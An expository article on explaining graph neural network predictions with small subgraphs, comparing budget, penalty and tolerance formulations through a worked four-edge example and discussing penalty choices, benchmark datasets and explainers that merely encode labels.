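# Subgraph explanations for graph neural networks: minimising performance loss under a size constraint

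## Graph neural networks and what it means to explain one by a subgraph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other uses include sorting scientific papers by topic from their citations and finding fraudulent accounts in a network of payments. Like most neural networks, a GNN outputs predictions without explanations. One common way to explain a prediction is to find a small part of the input graph, called an explanation subgraph, on which the trained model still gives nearly the same prediction. If a GNN classes a molecule as mutagenic (liable to cause mutations in DNA), the subgraph might be a nitro group, which is one nitrogen atom with two oxygens. Finding such a subgraph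 involves a trade-off between its size and how much of the model's performance it loses.

### Graphs and message passing

A computer can store a graph as two tables of numbers. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) defines them in the usual way. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per node, containing the data recorded about that node, such as which element an atom is. In a graph of four nodes in a line, P–Q–R–S, the row of A for Q is 1, 0, 1, 0, because Q has edges to P and R. In this example, each node has a single feature, with values 1, 2, 4 and 8 for P, Q, R and S respectively.

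A GNN works through these tables in layers. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing models fit one scheme, message passing. Within a layer, the model first forms a message along each edge from the current numbers of the two nodes. It then combines all the messages arriving at a node (aggregation), and finally it computes the node's new numbers from the combined message and the old ones (update). For a node v with neighbours N(v):

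m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), summed over all w in N(v)

new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

Here h_v is the node's representation, which starts as its row of X, and e_vw holds any features of the edge, such as the type of bond. Training fits the functions M and U, which are the same for every node. A mean or a maximum can replace the sum, because neither depends on the order of the neighbours.

For the line of four nodes, let the message be the neighbour's number, let aggregation be a sum, and let the update add half of that sum to the node's own number. Q receives 1 and 4, so it moves from 2 to 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5. Two layers give:

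| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 10 |
| After layer 2 | 4.25 | 10 | 16.25 | 14.5 |

A real network differs mainly in scale. Each entry is a vector of perhaps 16 or 32 numbers, M and U contain weight matrices, and there is usually a nonlinear step afterwards, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

After the last layer, the model turns the node representations into a prediction. In node classification, an output layer converts one node's representation into a score for each class. In graph classification, the model first pools all the nodes into one vector, for instance by averaging them, and then computes the class scores from that vector. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2.2 for "mutagenic" and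 0 for "non-mutagenic" become probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10.

The predicted probability of "mutagenic" is then 0.90. Cross-entropy measures how badly a prediction fits a given label. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label, which is 0.105 here and would be 2.303 if the probability fell to 0.10. Entropy measures how undecided the model is, whatever the label. It is −Σ p ln p over the classes, which gives 0.325 for probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and 0.693 for an even split. Swapping the two probabilities would flip the prediction but leave the entropy at 0.325. When the target is a distribution p instead of a single label, cross-entropy is −Σ p ln q, where q is the new prediction. Its lowest possible value is then the entropy of p rather than zero.

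### The computation graph

After two layers the value at P is 4.25. It depends on R, because R's value contributed to Q's in the first layer and Q's contributed to P's in the second. It does not depend on S, so P still ends at 4.25 if the feature of S changes from 8 to 100. The change reaches P only with a third layer, after which P's value is 20.75 instead of 9.25.

A GNN with L layers generally computes a node's representation from the part of the graph within L steps of it, called the node's computation graph. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) proves that masking the features of any node more than L steps away leaves the representation unchanged. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the best-known method of subgraph explanation, starts from the same observation.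 An explainer therefore need only search the computation graph, which had fewer than 100 nodes in the paper's experiments.

There is a small exception for edges. The widely used graph convolutional network scales each message by the degrees (numbers of neighbours) of the two nodes. A node exactly L steps away may have edges leading further out, and deleting one of those edges changes the node's degree, which slightly changes the weight of its message. Muschalik and colleagues' theorem still holds because masking a feature doesn't change any node's degree.

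In graph classification, the pooling step uses every node, so the computation graph is the whole input. An explanation can therefore be disconnected. For example, two nitro groups at opposite ends of a molecule can both affect the prediction. Muschalik and colleagues find that such distant parts can even interact when the layers after pooling are nonlinear, although no message passes between them. When the prediction is for a single node, an edge with no path to that node cannot influence it, and Ying and colleagues expect explanations to be connected.

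### Explaining one prediction

These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that the explainer takes a trained model with fixed weights, varies only the input, and records the model's output. Each explanation covers a single prediction, whereas model-level methods look for patterns that lead the model to predict a class in general. Some GNNs instead produce a rationale along with each prediction.

Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, define a factual explanation as a subgraph on which the model predicts the same label as on the full graph. A counterfactual explanation is a minimal change to the graph that makes the model predict a different label. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, illustrate the difference with a molecule that is mutagenic because it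 contains nitrobenzene, a nitro group on a six-carbon ring. Their factual subgraph contains the whole nitrobenzene structure plus some unneeded edges from other rings. Removing the three edges in their counterfactual subgraph breaks the structure, but those edges are too few to show what it was. The complete molecule also satisfies the definition of a factual explanation, so factual explanations need a limit on size.

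One reason to return a subgraph instead of a score for each edge is that some edges matter only in combination. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that is important only because another path closes a cycle with it. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a six-edge ring is complete and 0 otherwise. Scoring each edge by deleting it gives all six a score of 1, for a total of 6, although the output was only 1. Scoring each edge by adding it to an empty graph gives all six a score of 0. A standard compromise is the Shapley value, which averages an edge's contribution over every order in which the edges could be added, and it gives each edge 1/6. But a model that adds 1/6 for every edge present has the same Shapley values. Testing the models on a subgraph distinguishes them: with three of the six edges, the ring model outputs 0 and the additive model outputs 0.5.

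The nitro group may behave more like the ring. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of edges whose joint contribution exceeds the sum of their separate ones. A subgraph identifies a set of edges without showing how they combine. It can also leave out relevant edges. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, the smallest adequate subgraph will contain only one.

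There is decent evidence that trained GNNs respond to nitro groups. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a controlled test on 6,000 artificial graphs containing between zero and five nitro groups, in which the network's confidence in "mutagen" rose steadily with the number of groups. When there were none, the network tended to predict "non-mutagen" by default. Such a prediction is hard to explain with a subgraph, because it depends on something missing, and no part of the graph obviously represents that.

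### The standard test data

The same few datasets recur throughout this literature. Most of the artificial ones contain a planted motif, a small fixed pattern that determines the label, so explanations can be compared with a known answer. Ying and colleagues introduced BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, and *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) added BA-2motifs. "BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a method for generating random graphs in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

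| Dataset | Task | Size | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Nodes, 4 classes | 700 nodes, 2,055 edges | Top, middle or bottom of a five-node "house", or outside any house |
| Tree-Cycles | Nodes, 2 classes | 871 nodes, 971 edges | In a six-node cycle or in the tree |
| Tree-Grid | Nodes, 2 classes | 1,231 nodes, about 1,705 edges | In a 3-by-3 grid or in the tree |
| BA-2motifs | Graphs, 2 classes | 1,000 graphs, 25 nodes each | Contains a house or a five-node cycle |
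| MUTAG | Graphs, 2 classes | 4,337 molecules, about 30 atoms each | Mutagenic to a bacterium or not |
| Cora | Nodes, 7 classes | 2,708 papers, 5,278 citations | Research topic |

The table counts each edge once, as Villia and colleagues do. Luo and colleagues count both directions, so they report 4,110 edges for BA-Shapes. This difference matters when a paper limits the number of edges in an explanation.

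BA-Shapes consists of a 300-node random graph with 80 houses attached and some random extra edges. The two tree datasets start from a binary tree eight levels deep. Published descriptions give both of them 80 motifs, but that matches the node count only for Tree-Grid. Tree-Cycles has 871 nodes, which is the 511 nodes of the tree plus 60 six-node cycles. In BA-2motifs every node has the same constant features, so a model can use only the graph's structure. The motif in one class is a five-node cycle, and the motif in the other is a house, which is the same cycle with one extra edge across it.

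Cora has no planted motif, and each of its nodes has 1,433 features. Nobody knows which citations "really" make a paper belong to its topic, so an explanation on Cora can be judged only against the model's own behaviour.

MUTAG needs more care, partly because two datasets share the name. The original, from 1991, has 188 molecules, all of them nitro compounds according to *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025). *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, reports that 125 are highly mutagenic and 63 have little or no activity, so the presence of a nitro group cannot separate the classes. Work on GNN explanation mostly uses a larger set of 4,337 molecules, which *NICE* (2026) calls Mutagenicity and traces to a 2005 paper.

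Researchers also disagree about the correct explanation on the larger set. Ying and colleagues count carbon rings, nitro groups (NO₂) and amino groups (NH₂) as correct, and the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) likewise lists carbon rings with NO₂. Luo and colleagues observe that carbon rings occur in both classes and accept only NO₂ and NH₂, so they would count a highlighted ring as an error. Tan and colleagues reject NH₂ as well, because enzymes must activate it and the underlying experiments left those enzymes out. They take that argument from the 1991 paper, so it may not apply to the larger set, but they also cite a finding that NH₂ hardly correlates with the labels.

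Tan and colleagues' own candidate is nitrobenzene, which occurs in 448 mutagenic molecules and 83 non-mutagenic ones, so its presence is a good sign of mutagenicity. But 1,953 mutagenic molecules, about four in five, do not contain it. Mutagenicity has many other causes; *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) cites earlier work that links 39 structural motifs to it. Tan and colleagues therefore keep only 2,301 molecules, the mutagens that contain nitrobenzene and the non-mutagens that do not.

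## The optimisation problem and its three forms

Take one prediction of a trained model f, and let G be its computation graph. Explaining the prediction by a subgraph means choosing a subgraph S of G that solves this problem:

minimise L(f(G), f(S)) subject to size(S) ≤ K

Here L is the performance penalty, which measures how far the model's output on S falls short of its output on G. The size function might count the edges in S, for instance, and the budget K is the largest size allowed. Ying and colleagues brought this formulation to GNNs. Qu, Gao and colleagues (2025) state it in almost exactly this form in *RISE*, a method for explaining GNNs on three-dimensional molecules, and include the budget to avoid trivial solutions, such as returning all of G.

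The user must first decide what f(S) means, because a GNN needs some input in place of the parts that S leaves out. The simplest choice is to delete the edges outside S. However, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, point out that a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of those neighbours disappear. Their method replaces the message along each removed edge with a learned constant. Breustedt, Climaco and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay of Subset Selection and Informed Graph Neural Networks*, replace the missing parts with random values and average the penalty over many draws. The user has to choose the distribution of those values or learn it from the data.

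The user must also choose L, the size function and K. For K, Ying and colleagues used the size of the planted motif on artificial data and 10 on real data. The first choice requires knowing the size of the correct explanation, which nobody knows for a real prediction. They also describe K as a number of nodes in one sentence and a number of edges in the next, which would give different budgets for a house motif, with its five nodes and six edges. Methods that select node features as well as edges need a second budget for the features, as in Breustedt and colleagues' version.

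### A price or a tolerance instead of a budget

The penalised form drops the budget and charges for size:

minimise L(f(G), f(S)) + λ · size(S)

The size weight λ is the penalty for each edge in S, measured in units of loss. Adding an edge to S improves the total only if it lowers the loss by more than λ.

The reversed form swaps the roles of the two quantities. It looks for the smallest subgraph whose loss stays within a tolerance τ:

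minimise size(S) subject to L(f(G), f(S)) ≤ τ

Schlichtkrull and colleagues use this form. They need a tolerance above zero because a GNN is a smooth function, so removing even an unimportant edge will usually shift the output a little. Tan and colleagues also minimise size, but they constrain the predicted label instead of the loss. S must be a factual explanation, and removing it from the graph must also change the predicted label.

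All three forms are much older than GNN explanation. *Homotopy based algorithms for ℓ0-regularized least-squares* (Soussen, Idier and colleagues, 2014) compares them for the signal-processing problem of approximating a signal with a few elements from a large dictionary. It recommends a budget when the number of elements is known, a tolerance when the noise level is known, and a penalty when neither is. This reasoning carries over fairly well to GNN explanation. A budget suits a chemist who can inspect only ten bonds, and a tolerance suits an auditor who needs the label preserved. A penalty is harder to set, because users probably don't know in advance how much cross-entropy an edge is worth.

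### A model with four edges

Suppose that a computation graph has four edges, a, b, c and d, and that the model's score for the predicted class is

z = −1 + 2a + 2.2bc − d

Each letter is 1 if S keeps that edge and 0 otherwise. Edge a raises the score z by itself, edges b and c raise it only when both are present, and edge d lowers it. The probability of the predicted class is 1/(1 + e^−z), so the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^−z). With all four edges, z is 2.2, the probability is 0.90 and the loss is 0.105.

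Four edges give 16 subgraphs, few enough to check every one. The best at each size are:

| Edges kept | Best subgraph | Score z | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −1 | 0.27 | 1.313 |
| 1 | {a} | 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 2 | {b, c} | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.263 |
| 3 | {a, b, c} | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.040 |
| 4 | whole graph | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 |

The other eleven subgraphs each have a higher loss than the best one of their size. Edge b or c alone leaves the loss at 1.313, and d alone raises it to 2.127. Among the remaining pairs, {a, b} and {a, c} reach 0.313, {a, d} reaches 0.693, and {b, d} and {c, d} stay at 2.127. Among the remaining triples, {b, c, d} reaches 0.598, and {a, b, d} and {a, c, d} reach 0.693.

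The whole graph does not have the lowest loss, because edge d counts against the predicted class and dropping it makes the model more confident. This can happen with any loss that rewards confidence in the predicted class. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a GNN with a single linear layer, and no limit on size, the best subgraph consists of exactly the edges that push the score towards that class. A penalty that measures distance from the original output is zero on the whole graph by construction, so no subgraph can have a lower one.

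This also affects how a budget should work. With K = 4, the condition size(S) ≤ K still returns {a, b, c}, whereas a rule that always keeps exactly K edges must include d. Explainers often follow the second rule. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, Ying and colleagues' GNNExplainer produced explanations that averaged 6.00 edges on BA-Shapes and 15.00 on molecules, exactly the values of K.

The best subgraphs are not nested either. The best single edge is a, the best pair excludes a, and the best triple includes it again. An explainer that ranks the edges once and keeps the top one, two or three cannot find all three subgraphs, because each of its sets contains the one before. If it ranks a first, its pair will be {a, b} or {a, c} at best, with a loss of 0.313, no better than a alone. If it ranks b and c first, the single edge it keeps will be useless on its own.

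The three forms give these answers for the four-edge model:

| Subgraph returned | Budget K | Tolerance τ | Size weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.313 or more | above 1 |
| {a} | 1 | 0.313 to 1.313 | 0.137 to 1 |
| {b, c} | 2 | 0.263 to 0.313 | never |
| {a, b, c} | 3 or 4 | 0.040 to 0.263 | below 0.137 |
| whole graph | never | never | never |

If τ is below 0.040, no subgraph qualifies, so the reversed form has no solution. Requiring only that the label stay the same amounts to setting τ just under 0.693, the loss at a probability of one half, and {a} meets this requirement.

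Tan and colleagues' second condition changes that answer. Removing a leaves b, c and d, which score 0.2, so the label does not change and {a} fails. Removing b and c leaves a score of exactly 0, which is a tie rather than a change of label, so {b, c} also fails. The smallest subgraphs that pass both conditions are {a, b} and {a, c}. Each contains only one of the edges b and c, because removing either one disables both.

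### The trade-off curve

No value of λ makes the penalised form return {b, c}. The penalised objective is 0.313 + λ for {a}, 0.263 + 2λ for {b, c} and 0.040 + 3λ for {a, b, c}. For {b, c} to have the lowest value, λ would have to be both below 0.050, to beat {a}, and above 0.223, to beat {a, b, c}, which is impossible. As λ rises from zero, the answer is {a, b, c} until λ reaches about 0.137, and {a} after that. At the switch, {a} and {a, b, c} both have a value of about 0.450, while {b, c} has a value of about 0.537.

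Soussen and colleagues explain this geometrically by plotting each subgraph as a point, with its size on the horizontal axis and its loss on the vertical axis. A subgraph is Pareto optimal if no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In the example, the Pareto-optimal subgraphs are the first four in the table of best subgraphs. The whole graph is not Pareto optimal because {a, b, c} is smaller and has a lower loss. The Pareto-optimal points form the trade-off curve, and either raising the budget or tightening the tolerance step by step finds all of them.

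Minimising L + λ · size is equivalent to sliding a line of slope −λ up from below until it touches a point. The line can touch only points on the lower edge of the convex hull, which here runs from the empty subgraph to {a} and then straight to {a, b, c}. At size 2 this edge is at height 0.177, and {b, c} lies above it at 0.263. Soussen and colleagues call points on the edge supported solutions, and points like {b, c} non-supported.

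Every solution of the penalised form is also a solution of the budget form, for a budget equal to its own size. If another subgraph of that size or smaller had a lower loss, it would also have a lower penalised objective. Some solutions of the budget form, such as {b, c}, do not solve the penalised form for any λ. Soussen and colleagues prove the inclusion and show that the penalised solution stays constant over an interval of λ and then jumps.

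Whether a jump skips a size depends on how the lowest loss falls as the budget grows. In the four-edge model, the first edge lowers it by 1.000, the second by 0.050 and the third by 0.223. Because the second drop is smaller than the third, no λ returns {b, c}. If the coefficient of bc were 2.8 instead of 2.2, the drops would shrink at every step, from 1.000 to 0.160 to 0.131, and any λ between 0.131 and 0.160 would return {b, c}. *Relationship between the optimal solutions of least squares regularized with L0-norm* gives a similar criterion for least squares. It derives a sequence of critical values of λ from the best errors at each size. If the sequence is strictly decreasing, the budget and the penalty are almost completely equivalent. Otherwise, they agree only for some sizes.

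The drops always shrink if each edge adds its own fixed amount to z and the loss is ln(1 + e^−z). The best subgraphs then add edges in order from most to least helpful, so they are also nested. The mismatch in the example arises because b and c help only in combination. Such combinations are a main reason for returning a subgraph instead of separate edge scores, so a penalty is least reliable as a substitute for a budget on the models that most need subgraph explanations.

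A stronger combination makes the curve harder to use in any form of the problem. For the model that responds only to a complete six-edge ring, every subgraph with fewer than six edges has the same loss as the empty one. A size limit of five edges therefore gives no lower loss than a limit of zero, and as λ rises the optimal subgraph jumps from six edges to none.

### Limiting the average size over a dataset

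Some papers state the problem for a whole dataset. They choose an explainer, a function Ψ that returns a subgraph for any input graph, and limit only the expected number of edges in that subgraph. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) calls a classifier (s, ζ)-explainable if some explainer meets two conditions. Its explanations must have at most s edges on average, and once the explanation is known, the rest of the graph must add at most ζ of information about the prediction. A classifier that ignores its input meets the second condition trivially, because the graph carries no information about its prediction.

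Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, turn this into an optimisation problem:

minimise E[ d(f(G), P(prediction | graph contains Ψ(G))) ] subject to E[size(Ψ(G))] ≤ s

E is the average over graphs, and d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. The comparison here is with the model's predictions across all graphs that contain the subgraph, not just its output on the subgraph alone. Chen, Ni and colleagues describe these predictions as generally difficult to evaluate.

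The two comparisons can give different results. In BA-2motifs the house contains the five-node cycle, so the cycle occurs in graphs of both classes. A planted cycle would then be a poor explanation by this definition, even if the model predicted the correct class from the cycle alone. The problem disappears if an explanation must include every edge that the graph has between the chosen nodes, because the house then does not contain the cycle. *PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition with this requirement.

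A limit on average size allows a few very large explanations if many others are small. It can also change which explanations are best. Suppose a dataset consists of two graphs that both behave like the four-edge example, and the average budget is two edges. Returning {b, c} for both gives an average loss of 0.263. Returning {a} for one and {a, b, c} for the other also uses two edges on average but lowers the average loss to 0.177, so {b, c} is no longer the best choice. The lower loss is the height of the string at size 2, because averaging over graphs makes the points between {a} and {a, b, c} reachable. A limit on average size therefore behaves much more like a penalty than a limit on each explanation does.

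### Replacing the budget with a penalty in practice

Papers commonly state the budget form and then optimise the penalised one. Ying and colleagues set a maximum size, but keep explanations small by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1 (together, the mask) and adding the sum of these weights to the loss. Breustedt and colleagues replace their two budgets with two weighted penalties, and Chen, Ni and colleagues likewise replace the limit on expected size with a weighted penalty. Qu and colleagues say that earlier methods use the penalty to enforce the budget. According to He, Rafiey and colleagues, the most popular implementations of GNNExplainer, including the one in the PyTorch Geometric library, also add a size penalty. He, Rafiey and colleagues call this penalty a "subgraph size constraint", although it does not rule out any size.

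Replacing the budget K with a penalty weighted by λ is harmless when the loss and the size measure are both convex, because the two forms then produce the same set of solutions. Soussen and colleagues note this for the lasso, a standard method in statistics. A GNN's loss is generally not a convex function of its edge weights, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, so a suitable λ is not guaranteed to exist for every K.

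In the four-edge example, how much the substitution matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone with a budget of 2 who uses a penalty will get either {a}, which leaves one edge of the budget unused, or {a, b, c}, which exceeds it. Choosing {a} over {b, c} raises the loss by only 0.050, but the two subgraphs have no edge in common, so a reader would get a completely different account of the prediction.

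Letting an algorithm choose λ does not remove the gap. Schlichtkrull and colleagues optimise the weight along with the explainer. The weight multiplies the amount by which the loss exceeds the tolerance, and it grows whenever the loss is too high. Suppose the tolerance in the four-edge example is 0.27, for which the reversed form returns {b, c}. At a low weight, the best choice is {a}, whose loss is too high, so the weight grows. Once the weight is high enough, the best choice becomes {a, b, c}, whose loss is well within the tolerance, so the weight shrinks again. It settles where {a} and {a, b, c} are equally good, and at that weight {b, c} is worse than both.

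A value of λ that suits one dataset may also be meaningless on another, whereas a budget of 15 edges means the same thing on both. Tan and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method determines the size of an explanation automatically, while GNNExplainer requires the user to choose K. But their method still needs a weight, λ, which in their version multiplies the performance term, so larger values should favour larger explanations. They set λ to 20 for NCI1, a set of compounds tested against lung cancer, and to 1,000 for their subset of MUTAG. The explanations were nevertheless smaller on MUTAG, averaging 14.95 edges compared with 17.7 on NCI1.

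## The performance penalty: what counts as keeping the prediction

The losses calculated so far for the four-edge model are cross-entropies with the predicted class, which GNNExplainer also minimises. Ying and colleagues start from a different quantity, the mutual information between the label and the subgraph, and the last step of their derivation changes the problem being solved.

### From mutual information to cross-entropy

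Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph S that maximises

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = S)

Here Y is the label, H(Y) is its entropy, and H(Y | G = S) is the entropy of the model's output when it receives only S. The model's weights are fixed, so H(Y) is the same whichever subgraph the explainer tries. Dropping it leaves the conditional entropy:

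minimise −Σ P(y | S) ln P(y | S), summed over all classes y

Finally, they replace this entropy with the cross-entropy for a single class:

minimise −ln P(ŷ | S), where ŷ is the class that the model predicts on the whole graph

The starting expression is only loosely a mutual information. A true mutual information averages over many possible values of both quantities, but S here is one particular subgraph. The expression can also be negative, which a true mutual information cannot. In the four-edge example, it is about −0.26 for {a} if H(Y) is the entropy of the output on the whole graph, 0.325. This doesn't affect the choice of subgraph, because H(Y) is the same for every S.

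Replacing entropy with cross-entropy affects which edges are chosen. Ying and colleagues say that minimising the entropy in effect maximises the probability of the predicted class, but the four-edge model is a counterexample. On {d} alone the score is −2, so the model gives the predicted class a probability of only 0.119 and favours the other class fairly strongly, with an entropy of 0.365. On {a} the model keeps its prediction with a probability of 0.731 and an entropy of 0.582. With a budget of one edge, the entropy criterion therefore returns {d}, the one edge that counts against the prediction. The cross-entropies are 2.127 for {d} and 0.313 for {a}, so the final objective returns {a}. With a budget of two, the entropy criterion still returns {d}, because no pair has a lower entropy.

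With two classes, the probability and entropy criteria rank subgraphs that keep the predicted label in the same order, because a higher probability for that label always means lower entropy. With three classes, the rankings can differ even among subgraphs that keep the label. For example, output probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 have an entropy of 0.688, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.950. The first output is better by entropy, but the second gives the predicted class a higher probability.

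Ying and colleagues present the cross-entropy version as a computationally efficient modification for users who want to know why the model predicts a certain class. It saves almost no computation for a single subgraph, because each criterion needs one run of the model. Its main advantage is that it specifies which class should get a high probability.

### Confidence in the class, or closeness to the original output

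Cross-entropy with the predicted class is one way to measure performance loss. The simplest alternative is label agreement, where the penalty is zero if the model predicts the same class on S as on G and one otherwise. Total variation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance compare all the class probabilities. The KL distance from the original output p to the new output q is Σ p ln(p/q), which equals the cross-entropy with p as the target minus the entropy of p. For a model that predicts a number instead of a class, the usual penalty is the squared difference between the two outputs. The last column below treats the score z as such a number.

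| Subgraph | Probability | Label kept | Entropy | Cross-entropy | Total variation | KL distance | Squared error in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {d} | 0.119 | no | 0.365 | 2.127 | 0.781 | 1.603 | 17.64 |
| {a} | 0.731 | yes | 0.582 | 0.313 | 0.169 | 0.088 | 1.44 |
| {b, c} | 0.769 | yes | 0.541 | 0.263 | 0.132 | 0.058 | 1.00 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.961 | yes | 0.165 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 1.00 |
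| whole graph | 0.900 | yes | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping edge d raises the probability, which counts as an improvement under cross-entropy but as a loss under all three distances. It also counts as an improvement under a signed difference in probability. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes such a criterion, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for explanations of text classifiers. It is the original probability minus the probability on the selected part, and lower values are better. Its value for {a, b, c} is −0.061, which counts as better than the whole input's value of 0.

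Whether that is a flaw depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation of what supports the predicted class doesn't need d. But d is part of the reason the model's probability was 0.900 and not higher, so an explanation of the actual output should include it. Including evidence against the prediction can reduce a distance penalty but never cross-entropy.

The choice of penalty also changes which subgraphs can be selected by varying the size weight λ. Under cross-entropy, {b, c} is never selected. Under the KL distance, {b, c} is selected when λ is between 0.0292 and 0.0300, and {a, b, c} is never selected.

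When there are more than two classes, cross-entropy with the predicted class ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If the output changes from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the cross-entropy stays at 0.511, but the total variation distance between the two outputs is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.22. The difference could matter to a chemist who wants to know which class the model ranked second.

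KL distance and total variation usually lead to similar conclusions, because a small KL distance guarantees a small total variation. This result is known as Pinsker's inequality, and *FACE* (2025) uses it in explaining image classifiers through concepts. Total variation, as defined here, is at most the square root of half the KL distance. For {a}, the bound is 0.210 and the actual value is 0.169. The KL distance has no upper limit, so *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 − exp(−KL), which gives 0.085 for {a} and 0.799 for {d}.

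Lee and Mitrai (2026), in *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems*, use the squared error. Their GNN predicts the best inlet flow for a chemical reactor at 20 points in time, and its input graph links the variables of the control problem to the constraints that contain them. The penalty is the squared difference between the flows predicted from the subgraph and from the whole graph, plus terms that penalise size. In their test case, the explanations changed the predicted flow by 0.34 litres per minute on average. But a squared error depends on the units, so measuring the flow in millilitres would multiply the error by a million, and λ would have to grow by the same factor to give the same explanation.

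### The model's prediction or the true label

In the reactor example, the GNN's predictions differed from the true optimum by an average of 0.75 litres per minute. Lee and Mitrai measure the penalty from the GNN's prediction, so a good explanation reproduces the GNN's errors too. This is the right target for explaining the model, because measuring from the true optimum would instead identify the parts of the graph that could have led the model to the correct answer.

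For classification, Ying and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote. They use the predicted class to explain why the model made its prediction, and the true class to find out how to make it predict a desired class. The two classes are the same whenever the model is right. Suppose the four-edge model is wrong and the other class is the true one. The best single edge is then d, with a loss of 0.127, if the target is the true class, but a if the target is the predicted class.

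Papers do not always make clear whether the target is the true label or the GNN's own prediction. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Shirani and Luo, 2024) describes its target as the ground-truth label in its theory, but trains its explainer on the GNN's predictions. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) fixes the target as the predicted class before removing anything, and warns that its conclusions may not hold for the true class.

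### Subgraphs that merely encode the label

Huang and colleagues also show what can go wrong if the penalty measures information without running the model on the subgraph. They consider an explainer that serves a whole dataset and minimises

I(G, S) + α · H(Y | S)

subject to a limit on the expected number of edges. I(G, S) is the mutual information between the input graph and its explanation, and it discourages explanations that reveal more of the graph than necessary. H(Y | S) now means the uncertainty that remains about the label for someone who sees S and knows how often each explanation goes with each label.

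An explainer could return a carbon–carbon bond for every mutagenic molecule and a carbon–hydrogen bond for every other molecule. The bond would then determine the label, so H(Y | S) would be zero with a single edge, even though neither bond has anything to do with mutagenicity. Huang and colleagues call this signalling, and they prove that for a broad class of tasks the objective has an optimal solution of this kind, in which S depends on the graph only through its label.

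The proof starts from any optimal explainer and replaces its explanation for each graph with one drawn at random from those it gives to graphs with the same label. This preserves the joint distribution of explanations and labels, so H(Y | S) does not change. The new explanation depends on the graph only through its label, so I(G, S) cannot increase. The new explainer is therefore also optimal.

The theorem assumes that some function h assigns each graph a label that captures all the information the graph contains about Y. This holds if Y is the model's predicted class, since the graph determines that class. Huang and colleagues give an example where it fails. The input is two fair coin flips, and Y copies the first flip with probability p and the second otherwise. If p is 0.7, the probability that Y is heads is 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0, depending on the flips, and a function with two values cannot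 distinguish four probabilities. This exception does little to limit the theorem, because the proof also works if h returns a probability instead of a label, in which case the explanation encodes the probability.

A more important limitation is that a shuffled explanation may not be part of the graph it is supposed to explain. For example, a mutagenic molecule without a nitro group might receive one as its explanation. The formal objective limits the size of S but does not require S to be a subgraph of G, so the theorem leaves open whether explainers that must return subgraphs of G can signal.

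An explanation can preserve the prediction without showing any of the nodes that determined it, if every graph contains the same few markers. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, prove this for several self-explainable GNNs, which train an explainer and a classifier together. In their main example, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The explainer counts the red and blue nodes, then returns the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier learns which label each returned colour stands for and is always right, but the explanation never shows a red or blue node.

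Azzolin and colleagues then deliberately trained three such models to return irrelevant nodes. On MUTAG, the models' accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of normal, and their explanations matched the planted ones with F1 scores (which combine missed and wrongly included nodes) of 93 to 95%. Signalling also occurs outside graph models. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) report that a method called L2X classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from one selected pixel, because it trained the part that chose the pixel together with the part that read it.

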